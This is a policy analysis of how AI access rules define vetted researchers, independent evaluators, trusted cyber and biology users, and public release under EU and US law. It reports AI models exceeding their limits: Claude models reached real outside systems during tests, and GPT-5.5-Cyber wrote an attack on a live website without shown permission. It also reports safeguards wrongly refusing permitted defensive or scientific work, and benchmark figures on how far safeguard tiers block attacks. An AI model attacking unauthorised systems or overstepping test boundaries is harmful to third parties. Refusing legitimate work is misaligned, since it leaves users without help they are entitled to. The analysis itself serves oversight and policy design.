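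This regime covers platform data and doesn't entitle anyone to an AI model's weights, activations or gradients. Researchers can apply only for data from designated platforms and search engines (European Commission, 2025). The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and that it is unclear how far the duties apply to the rest of the chatbot. Researchers may be able to request data on how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, which is different from testing the underlying model for dangerous capabilities.

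The conditions in Article 40(8) are still a useful example for model access. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, contains detailed rules on what applicants have to provide.

| Condition | What the applicant provides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation, as the copyright directive defines it | Employment contract or proof of another legal link | Institution |
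| Independence from commercial interests | Declaration covering the specific project | Independence |
| Open funding | Funder, amount, type and duration of each contribution | Independence |
| Ability to protect the data | Risks, planned safeguards and, for instance, a commitment letter from the institution | Security |
| Necessary and proportionate access | Reasons for the data and period requested | Purpose |
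| Research on systemic risks or their mitigation | Description of the planned work | Purpose |
| Free publication of results | Written commitment | Purpose |

None of these conditions directly tests whether the applicant is a good researcher, so affiliation serves as a proxy for competence. That may work for platform data, where a weak study mostly wastes time, but an incompetent test of an AI model could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

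Under Article 40(8), as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the status covers only the research described in the application. A professor with approval to study election content can't use it to request advertising data. Model developers could copy this limit, since a researcher who needs log-probabilities for one project may not need them for the next.

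Each EU country has a public authority called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base does the vetting. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, but that coordinator gives only an opinion. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request for the data or explain to the researcher why it won't. It can extend this deadline if it gives reasons.

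The platform can then ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or access would create significant security or confidentiality problems. Under the delegated act, commercial concerns don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify a more secure way of providing the data. If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator doesn't have to take part and keeps the final decision. According to Mondaq, access can still be monitored and withdrawn after approval.

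### What the first applications have shown

On 28 October 2025, the day applications opened, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities asked for TikTok data on paid political content. Two of the applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), describe in *If at first you don’t succeed* how the Irish coordinator rejected the application on five of seven points. The team had not proved its affiliation, because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. It also had not said enough about its independence, its security, its need for the data, or how it would publish results without exposing personal information.

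This is one early case, from before the coordinators had published most of their guidance, and the applicants blame much of the failure on their own preparation. But two full-time university employees would pass almost any institutional test, and they failed this one over paperwork. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is an institutional project that needs the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Researchers at small institutions may not have such colleagues. A developer could avoid some of these failures by listing the documents and languages it accepts and letting applicants supply anything missing.

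Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said that nobody had obtained access by then (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarised a conference talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller said that coordinators still had not approved any application for non-public data.

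Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote earlier that month that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch itself describes only requesting data, so Bruns's account is more likely to be right. Bruns's summary also says that only researchers at academic institutions can apply, but the EU definition can include non-profits outside universities, which matters for applicants such as AlgorithmWatch.

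Article 40(12) has a lighter rule for data that is already publicly accessible. It drops the affiliation condition but keeps the conditions on commercial interests, funding, security and necessity. Platforms vet these requests themselves. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this access. The Commission also rejected attempts to make access depend on institutional affiliation or an EU location, according to the netzpolitik.org article *Digital Services Act*.

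In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access for research on the Hungarian elections. In July the Commission accepted X's promise to reform its vetting so that it would not exclude eligible researchers "in error". *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) notes that outsiders do not yet know what the new process will look like.

Non-public and public data differ in sensitivity, so comparing the two systems doesn't fairly test who vets better. Both failures are still relevant to AI developers. Despite precise conditions, a careful public authority approved nobody in almost a year, and a company with an interest in refusing rejected over 95 per cent. A rule should also set a deadline, require written reasons and let applicants appeal to someone other than the person who refused them.

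### Independent evaluators under EU rules

Unlike researchers, who usually choose their own questions, evaluators answer questions that someone else needs answered, such as whether a model can help build a weapon, and a release decision may depend on the result. The definition of an evaluator therefore needs a stronger test of competence than the definition of a vetted researcher, and a different test of independence.

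The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. To count as independent, they must not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and the company must not control their conclusions.

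A company may do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already gone through risk assessment. It may also do without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

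The exception for a failed search makes the qualification criteria important. A company that requires expensive security certificates, or five years of experience with a technique that has existed for two, can search in good faith and still find no qualified evaluator. It should publish its criteria before the search and explain each rejection, so that the EU's AI Office can tell whether evaluators are scarce or the criteria are unreasonable.

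The evaluators in Article 92 of the AI Act work for the public authority instead. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission, not the developer, appoints any independent experts who do this on its behalf. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

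These experts must meet the criteria in Article 68 for the Commission's scientific panel. They must have expertise in AI, be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively, and be independent of *any* provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Code requires independence only from the company under evaluation. An evaluator with large contracts from OpenAI might therefore be independent enough to test an Anthropic model under the Code, but not under Article 92.

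The stricter rule prevents a developer's contractor from evaluating a competitor, but it also reduces the number of eligible evaluators. Several of the best-known evaluators work with more than one developer, as in the agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier. It is hard to gain experience with unreleased models without working with the companies that develop them.

### When the developer pays

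Evaluators have tried to set common terms. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and treats conflicts of interest as a threat to it. Payment by the audited company is the obvious conflict, because an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to please the client.

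Banning developers from paying evaluators would make evaluators depend on donors and governments, which have their own interests and may not fund enough work. Contract terms can instead reduce the developer's influence. The fee should not depend on the findings, and the developer should not be able to withhold it because of an unfavourable draft. The evaluator should decide its own methods and conclusions and publish who paid.

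The size of the fee relative to the evaluator's income also matters. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 each to two evaluators, one with an annual income of $10 million and the other with $800,000. The fee is 5 per cent of the first evaluator's income and more than 60 per cent of the second's. Even if both accept fixed fees and control their own conclusions, only the first could easily afford to lose the client. No study establishes a safe percentage, so a rule that sets a limit should describe it as a judgement.

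Free computing, hardware, office space, early access to models and the prospect of a job can be worth more to an evaluator than its fee, so a declaration about payment should cover them too. It should also cover staff who recently worked for the developer or are negotiating to join it.

### Why "trusted third party" is ambiguous

Access policies often refer to "trusted third parties", a phrase Kembery and Reed asked companies to define in 2024. A policy that promises "oversight by a trusted third party" could mean a tester who receives access to a model, an intermediary who decides which testers get access, or an intermediary who holds the model or data while the testers work.

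The Digital Services Act separates the roles involved in data access. The researcher receives the data, the coordinator decides whether to grant access, and a separate company may run the secure computing environment where the data stays. The delegated act also sets different requirements for each role. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests relevant to their project. Outside experts who advise a coordinator must have no conflict of interest, such as ties to the applicants or to the platform. The operator of a secure environment must give each user a separate identity, keep access logs and provide enough computing power for the research.

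AI access rules should name evaluators, custodians and decision-makers separately, because each role has different requirements. An evaluator needs technical skill and the freedom to publish. A custodian that only stores encrypted weights needs strong security but may not need to understand evaluations. A decision-maker should have nothing to gain from the applications it decides on. If a leading evaluation company decided who else may test a model, it could turn away its competitors, even if its own tests were excellent. The rules should also state whether one body may hold two of these roles.

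### Four applicants

The table applies the EU definitions to four hypothetical applicants who want log-probabilities and an unfiltered version of a developer's model for a safety study. It does so by analogy, because Article 40 would not cover their request.

| Applicant | Research organisation | Conditions for vetted researchers | Evaluator under the Code | Expert under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
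| University laboratory funded by a rival developer | Yes | Doubtful, because of the funder's commercial interest | Yes, if skilled and secure | Doubtful |
| Non-profit evaluator paid by the developer | Probably, if research is its main goal | Doubtful, because of the fee | Depends on how much it relies on the fee | Doubtful |
| Unaffiliated researcher with a strong record | No | No | Possible, if secure | Possible |
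| Another AI company's research division | No | No | Possible | No |

The university laboratory passes the institutional test because the relevant entity is the university, and a grant to one laboratory doesn't give the rival decisive influence over the university. Recital 11 of the copyright directive encourages partnerships with companies. But the rival would benefit from learning how to bypass the developer's safeguards, or from a damaging report. The laboratory would still pass the Code's independence test, because it has no ties to the developer whose model it tests. A sensible rule would require the laboratory to disclose the grant, keep the rival away from raw outputs and drafts, and fund this project from another source. If the grant contract gives the rival early access to results, the developer should refuse access to the model until the contract changes.

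The non-profit evaluator has the opposite conflict, since it may be too lenient with the developer. It can still be a research organisation under the copyright directive, because a paying client doesn't necessarily have decisive influence. For an evaluation that the developer commissions, the fee should be acceptable if the evaluator has other income and controls its methods and conclusions, but not if a regulator will rely on the result as its only independent evidence. The same organisation could therefore qualify for one task and not the other, and a general certificate of "independence" would not show this.

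Unaffiliated researchers fall outside the EU definition, regardless of the quality of their work. They could fare better under Article 92, which concerns individual experts with the right skills and no ties to AI providers. Their main practical problem is security, which a developer could solve by having them work in its own secure environment or by letting a university or non-profit host them and take responsibility for the material. The developer could test their competence through past work or a short practical exercise. The rule should offer this route explicitly, because staff will probably reject these applications if the form only has a box for "institution".

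The research division may have the most skilled staff and the best security of the four, but it fails the EU definition because research isn't the company's primary goal. Moving the division into a non-profit subsidiary might change that, but the parent's control would then raise the question of preferential access. On a literal reading of the Code, a rival's division could count as independent because it doesn't depend on the developer under evaluation. Drafters should close this gap by excluding competitors and the bodies they control from the evaluator category.

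Excluding every company would be too strict. A drug company's toxicologists may be well placed to judge whether a model gives useful advice on poisons, and their employer may not compete with the developer. They could work as named experts on an evaluator's team, with access only to the relevant outputs and a ban on commercial use. The definition of "research organisation" can stay narrow if the access rule covers such experts separately.

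## Defining trusted users by identity, purpose and security

Many people who want more than public access aren't interested in how a model works. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its network and report the weak points, wants the model to stop refusing its requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run "trusted access" programmes that vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). These programmes mainly change which safeguards apply and don't usually reveal the model's internals.

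Vetting can determine which version of a model someone may use. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only members of a trusted-access programme can use Mythos.

A company deciding whom to trust can check who applicants are, what they intend to do, which systems they may lawfully test, and how well they protect their access. The 2026 programmes cover all four, but the evidence is very uneven.

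### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) set out three levels of access. By default, users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure could get GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised attacks. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

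In OpenAI's demonstration of the top two access levels, a user asked for an attack on a live website. The middle level declined and offered defensive checks, while the top level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, wrote the attack and tried it on a local test service. The request named the website but included no proof that the user was allowed to test it.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, and its levels are called Standard, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work, including incident response and malware analysis. Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. In late November 2026 OpenAI listed these differences on its help page:

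| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
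| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue approval has no effect on OpenAI's newest general models. A contract that promises "Blue access" therefore gives a security team fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol.

After a company is approved, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and it must also be on for the request. The company can therefore limit reduced refusals to staff who need them and keep them out of any product its customers use. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak access or pass it on to customers.

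### Proving identity and securing the account

Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, although OpenAI says a few may have Red as an exception. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, live where Daybreak is available, and pass an identity check. They also need OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting and at least one physical security key. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the account requirements.

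The key matters because someone else could use the account after the identity check. A thief can trick a user into typing a password on a fake website, but can't copy the secret off a qualifying key. When a user registers a key, OpenAI checks signed information from the device about which model of key it is. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. If the user turns off Advanced Account Security, OpenAI can withdraw approval, and the user then has to verify their identity again and reapply.

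Organisations go through a separate process. In May, they could attest that their staff used phishing-resistant sign-in, whereas individuals had to enable it on their accounts. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI now verifies the organisation's security setup and accepts API requests only from registered internet addresses.

The identity check can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and told their owners to apply again. It has not said how many accounts were affected. Support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

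The purpose test is much looser. Applicants describe their organisation, their security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI weighs the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor could favour a company that sells security software to thousands of firms over a hospital that only wants to protect itself, but OpenAI gives no weights or thresholds. OpenAI concedes in its enterprise form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

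### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic merged two access schemes in October 2026. Project Glasswing had opened Anthropic's Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program had let vetted security teams use the Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That result helps explain why Anthropic wanted to admit more defenders.

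The combined programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, development of attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
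| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None |
| Security an organisation attests | Multi-factor login, and API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

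Defense Access is for security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, and independent researchers. Individuals prove their identity with an official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys.

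For Red Team Access, the evidence required depends on the kind of applicant. A company's own testing team must show that the company has a security programme, for example with an ISO 27001 certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also prove its skill, for example with professional certificates or a redacted test report.

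A testing firm can qualify with much less. One recent credit in its own name in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is enough evidence, though Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic's published requirements don't require testing firms to confirm that they have permission for each test, although they are the applicants most likely to attack systems that belong to someone else. Firms do need separate approval before using Claude for clients. In its October guidance, Anthropic limited such work to code and systems that the client owns or operates.

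Many Red Team conditions don't suit an individual. For example, a background check on staff means little when the staff is one person. But eligibility depends more on legal form than on risk. A self-employed tester may be able to apply if they have a registered firm and a CVE credit in the firm's name, while an equally skilled tester without a firm can't.

Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications in depth with the US government. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and list the work they can't do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an organisation, since most operators only need help with defence. Yet Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for the models they already use, so the tier also includes organisations Anthropic chose under earlier criteria. Before the merger, Anthropic had extended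 Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Anthropic also considers facts that applicants can't easily change. It may refuse an organisation that local law could force to hand over access, or one that mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Both grounds concern what might happen to the access later, even if the applicant is honest.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse. *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default retention period for Mythos models as 30 days. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it. A planned system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would let eligible customers store the data in their own cloud while automated monitoring continues. Where the data is stored matters to security teams because their prompts may include a client's unpatched weaknesses.

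Such rules can easily become ambiguous. For example, Anthropic first tells Red Team applicants on its page to replace API keys at least every seven days, but the page's setup instructions require API keys to be turned off for this tier. A company that replaces its keys every week would meet only the first requirement.

### What the tier test shows

To test whether the tiers change what a user can achieve, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The model had five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards. The results for the tiers come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, and the last row from Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2.

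| Safeguards | Attempts blocked | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| None | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The difference between Defense and Red Team is clearly large. It comes from the safeguards rather than a lack of skill, since all four attempts that were not blocked under Defense Access succeeded, though those four may have involved easier challenges or steps that looked less suspicious.

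The results don't test the boundary between Red Team and Specialized Access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) treats the 67.6 per cent as the Specialized result, which would make the two tiers equal. But Red Team users are still blocked from actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. No Red Team attempt was blocked, so the challenges evidently didn't trigger those safeguards. Testing this boundary would require tasks that Specialized Access allows and Red Team Access forbids.

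The sample is also small. If the 50 attempts were independent, 34 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 54 to 79 per cent, and four successes with a rate of about 3 to 19 per cent. Repeated attempts at the same ten challenges are probably not independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger. A safeguard that failed 5 per cent of the time would still have an 8 per cent chance (0.95^50) of blocking all 50 attempts. The 67.6 per cent also can't be a simple count from 50 attempts, because that would require 33.8 successes. It must come from a different number of attempts or another way of scoring.

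A count of blocked attempts also doesn't show how much help the user got before the block. Under Defense Access, Anthropic's safeguards stopped 46 attempts "at some point". If they stopped an attack just before its last step, the user might be able to finish it alone or with another model.

The test doesn't show whether honest defenders can do their work, because a safeguard that blocked every request would also get a perfect score against attackers. Judging Defense Access would require Anthropic to report how often its safeguards block permitted tasks, such as analysing malware from a real incident. The company warns that approved users at every tier may still have legitimate requests blocked.

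Anthropic ran the comparison on Opus 5.5, but members can now use Mythos 5.2, which scores 76.3 per cent on the benchmark. The same safeguards might be less effective on a more capable model.

The test also did not cover authorisation, because a benchmark challenge has no real owner who could give or refuse permission. A bank's own testers and a criminal can send the same request about the bank's network, and the only difference is that the testers have the bank's permission. An experiment could give the model identical tasks with a valid permission letter, a forged letter or no letter, and compare how often the safeguards block each.

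Models can't be relied on to make this judgement alone. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The incidents show why a statement in a prompt that "this is only a test" should not count as proof. They don't measure how well the tiers work, because those models ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

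### Biology programmes

Anthropic's approval for cybersecurity doesn't extend to biology. The company keeps its biology safeguards in place at every tier of the cyber programme and runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Its Mythos page describes the people admitted only as "vetted" life scientists, so applicants can learn little about the criteria there.

The public level has become less strict. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce wrongful refusals. Users still needed special approval for dual-use work (work that could help or harm), such as virology and toxicology. Biologists in other fields who needed approval in July might therefore not have needed it in August.

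OpenAI has several routes for biology:

| Route | Who can use it | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations using OpenAI's general models | Legitimate biological work, with extra information about the organisation and its planned use |
| GPT-Rosalind | Approved users in organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements, with a separate plan for academic laboratories at US universities | Health purpose, legitimate research, strong security and governance |
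| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | Biosafety and security controls, and the nature of the intended use |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* directs organisations that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind instead. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that buying a subscription doesn't give access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a third route, in which the models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons.

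Published accounts of the criteria for access to GPT-Rosalind differ. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve the model for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research, and maintain strong controls. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind for Life Sciences Research* gives the purpose as legitimate science with a clear public benefit. A laboratory that studies wheat diseases could meet the second description but not the first, so it would need to know whether "human health" is a requirement or just an example.

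A bank can authorise an attack on its own computers, but biology has no equivalent owner who can consent to research on a dangerous virus. A developer therefore has to rely more on the institution's biosafety controls and the details of the project. An approved laboratory can still employ someone with a harmful purpose, so a biology rule should name the approved users and projects as well as the institution.

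### The government's "trusted partners"

Some decisions about trust involve the US government. Otto reported for CyberScoop that the Trump administration's June 2026 executive order on AI security set up a voluntary framework in which developers submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before public release.

This order led to a list of "trusted partners". Roughly 20 customers reportedly received the first approvals for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the government reportedly published no criteria for choosing them. Choosing a model's customers requires different evidence from reviewing its dangers. Without criteria, a company left off the list can't tell whether its security was too weak, its purpose was unsuitable, or nobody had considered it. A firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access can at least compare itself with published criteria before it applies.

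The government's framework is formally voluntary, but the companies describe the government as more directly involved. After export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it for "a set of US organizations" following the government's approval. That wording does not specify whether the government chose the organisations or only approved the restart.

The list no longer limits who can use GPT-5.6. By late November OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards to users without Daybreak approval, and it said decisions on Blue and Red were its own. The government still helps review every new organisation for Anthropic's Specialized Access. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. It doesn't say whether the government can veto an applicant or only advise, so a rejected organisation may not know whose decision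 to challenge.

When AI companies choose the users themselves, they also affect competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A security firm with Red access can offer clients work that a rival without it may struggle to match.

### What a developer can verify

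OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they target, and whether they have permission. The programmes have made the most progress on identity.

| Check | What a developer can verify | What the programmes mostly take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who someone is | Photo document, live selfie, business registration, control of an account | Who else gives the user instructions |
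| What they intend | Past work, certificates, logs of how they use the model | The description of planned work |
| What they may lawfully test | Control of a system, or the owner's signed permission | Confirmation that each test is authorised |
| How well they protect access | Security key, login settings, expiry of API keys, registered addresses | Background checks, and controls on the organisation's own devices and network |

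Intent is the hardest to verify because it concerns the future. A record of responsible work is useful evidence, but an employee with an excellent record can still take a bribe. Anthropic bans any request with "stated malicious intent" at every tier, but this only excludes people who reveal their purpose. Reviewing logs can identify others later, for instance if an approved hospital starts asking how to break into a different company. This works less well when the harmful request resembles the approved work.

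Anthropic's system enforces some security conditions automatically. It keeps a workspace inactive until the workspace's settings meet the tier's requirements, and if an organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. For background checks and company devices, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that they are in place. An auditor could inspect these, but the added cost and delay might be worthwhile only for the most permissive tiers.

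Permission to test is easier to verify than the current rules imply. Anthropic already requires applicants who link a cloud account to run a command that proves they administer it. A developer could check targets the same way by asking a company to place a code on its website or servers before the model will attack them. If the applicant wants to test someone else's system, the developer could require a letter from the owner listing the addresses and dates of the test, and confirm it with the owner directly.

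Technical proof that a company controls its website's address doesn't show that it may authorize an attack on every system behind that address. A supplier may own the server that runs the company's payroll page and not have agreed to an attack. OpenAI's register of internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber doesn't solve this, because it is used to check where requests come from, not which system the user attacks. The developer would have to restrict the model's own connections to the approved targets. This works only when the developer controls the environment where the model runs, because a user who receives attack code as text can run it anywhere.

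A definition of "trusted penetration tester" could specify the evidence required for each check, such as a verified organisation with named users, at least one piece of past work that someone outside the organisation can confirm, proof of permission for every target, and security keys for every user. Each piece of evidence needs its own expiry date. A business registration may stay valid for years, but permission to test a target may last only two weeks, and the reduced safeguards for that target should end on the day the permission does.

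## Defining the public, release and foreign recipients

People whom a developer hasn't vetted get "public" access. The term needs a definition because laws have several terms for making something public, with different meanings. For example, a chatbot with millions of users can be "on the market" in the EU and "deployed" in California while the model behind it remains unpublished under US export rules.

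### Published, on the market, deployed

The US Export Administration Regulations govern exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. They don't cover most published, unclassified software or technology. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, defines publishing as making something available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

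Posting a file on an open website counts as publication, and so does selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one, but a file isn't published if recipients are banned from sharing copies. The rule keeps some encryption software, and files that a machine can use to make a gun, under control even after publication. Neither exception mentions AI models. A developer that offers a model only through a chat window hasn't published the model, because users receive its answers but not its weights.

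Under the EU AI Act, most duties for developers of general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the model's first "making available" in the EU. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* still had the same wording in August.

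The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of how a developer places a model on the market, such as by first offering it in the EU through an API, a download, a cloud service or a chatbot, or by copying it onto a customer's own computers. A model can therefore be on the market even if only one firm has it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

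It is somewhat unclear whether "commercial" covers a university laboratory that posts weights for free. The guidelines refer to the EU's general guidance on product rules and call for a case-by-case assessment.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines "deploy" as making such a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so providing it to one outside customer counts. The developer must publish a transparency report about a new model before or when deploying it.

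SB 53 excludes access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, so outside testers can start work before the report comes out. The word "primary" could cause disputes. For example, a company might give an unreleased model to 50 paying customers, ask for feedback and call them evaluators, even though most of them use it for ordinary work.

The transparency report must also give the model's "release date", which SB 53 doesn't define. If a model goes to selected customers in April and to everyone else in June, the developer could defend either date.

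### One download form under four rules

Suppose a US company that sells AI services posts a model's weights on its website. Anyone can download them after entering a name and affiliation in a form. Nobody checks the answers, and the licence lets people use, change and share the weights for any purpose.

| Rule | Does the download meet the definition? | What if the licence banned sharing? |
|---|---|---|
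| "Published" in US export rules | Probably | No |
| "Placing on the market" in the EU AI Act | Yes, if people in the EU can download the weights | Still yes |
| Open-source exemption in the EU AI Act | Only if the company uses the form purely for security | No |
| "Deploy" in SB 53 | Yes, if the model is large enough | Still yes |

The form resembles a subscription open to anyone, which counts as publication under the export rules. But the University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a guide for researchers, describes a public website as one with "no access controls", and a cautious lawyer might treat a compulsory form as a control. If staff read each form and turned some people away, the company's claim to have published the weights would be much weaker.

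Requiring recipients to fill in the form first makes no difference under the EU's market definition or SB 53. The company has still supplied the model to outsiders, and the number of recipients doesn't matter.

The open-source exemption is the hardest to apply. It frees developers from preparing technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Licences limited to research or non-commercial use do not qualify, nor do those that require a further licence above a certain number of users. However, the European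 Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions on especially risky uses.

The exemption also requires that the developer not charge for the model. The guidelines allow "user verification processes" for safety and security, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. This seems to permit the form, but a later paragraph treats requiring personal data like a charge, unless the developer uses the data "exclusively and strictly" for the model's security and gains nothing financially.

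A name is personal data, so whether the exemption applies depends on how the company uses the form. The company has a good argument for the exemption if it keeps the list only to trace stolen or misused copies, but it loses the exemption if its sales team emails the people on the list. Even counting how many universities downloaded the model, for use in a grant application, would probably go beyond security. The company could therefore lose the exemption from one year to the next without any visible change to the web page.

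The AI Act's exemption and SB 53 will rarely apply to the same model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise, and models with systemic risk can't use the exemption. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

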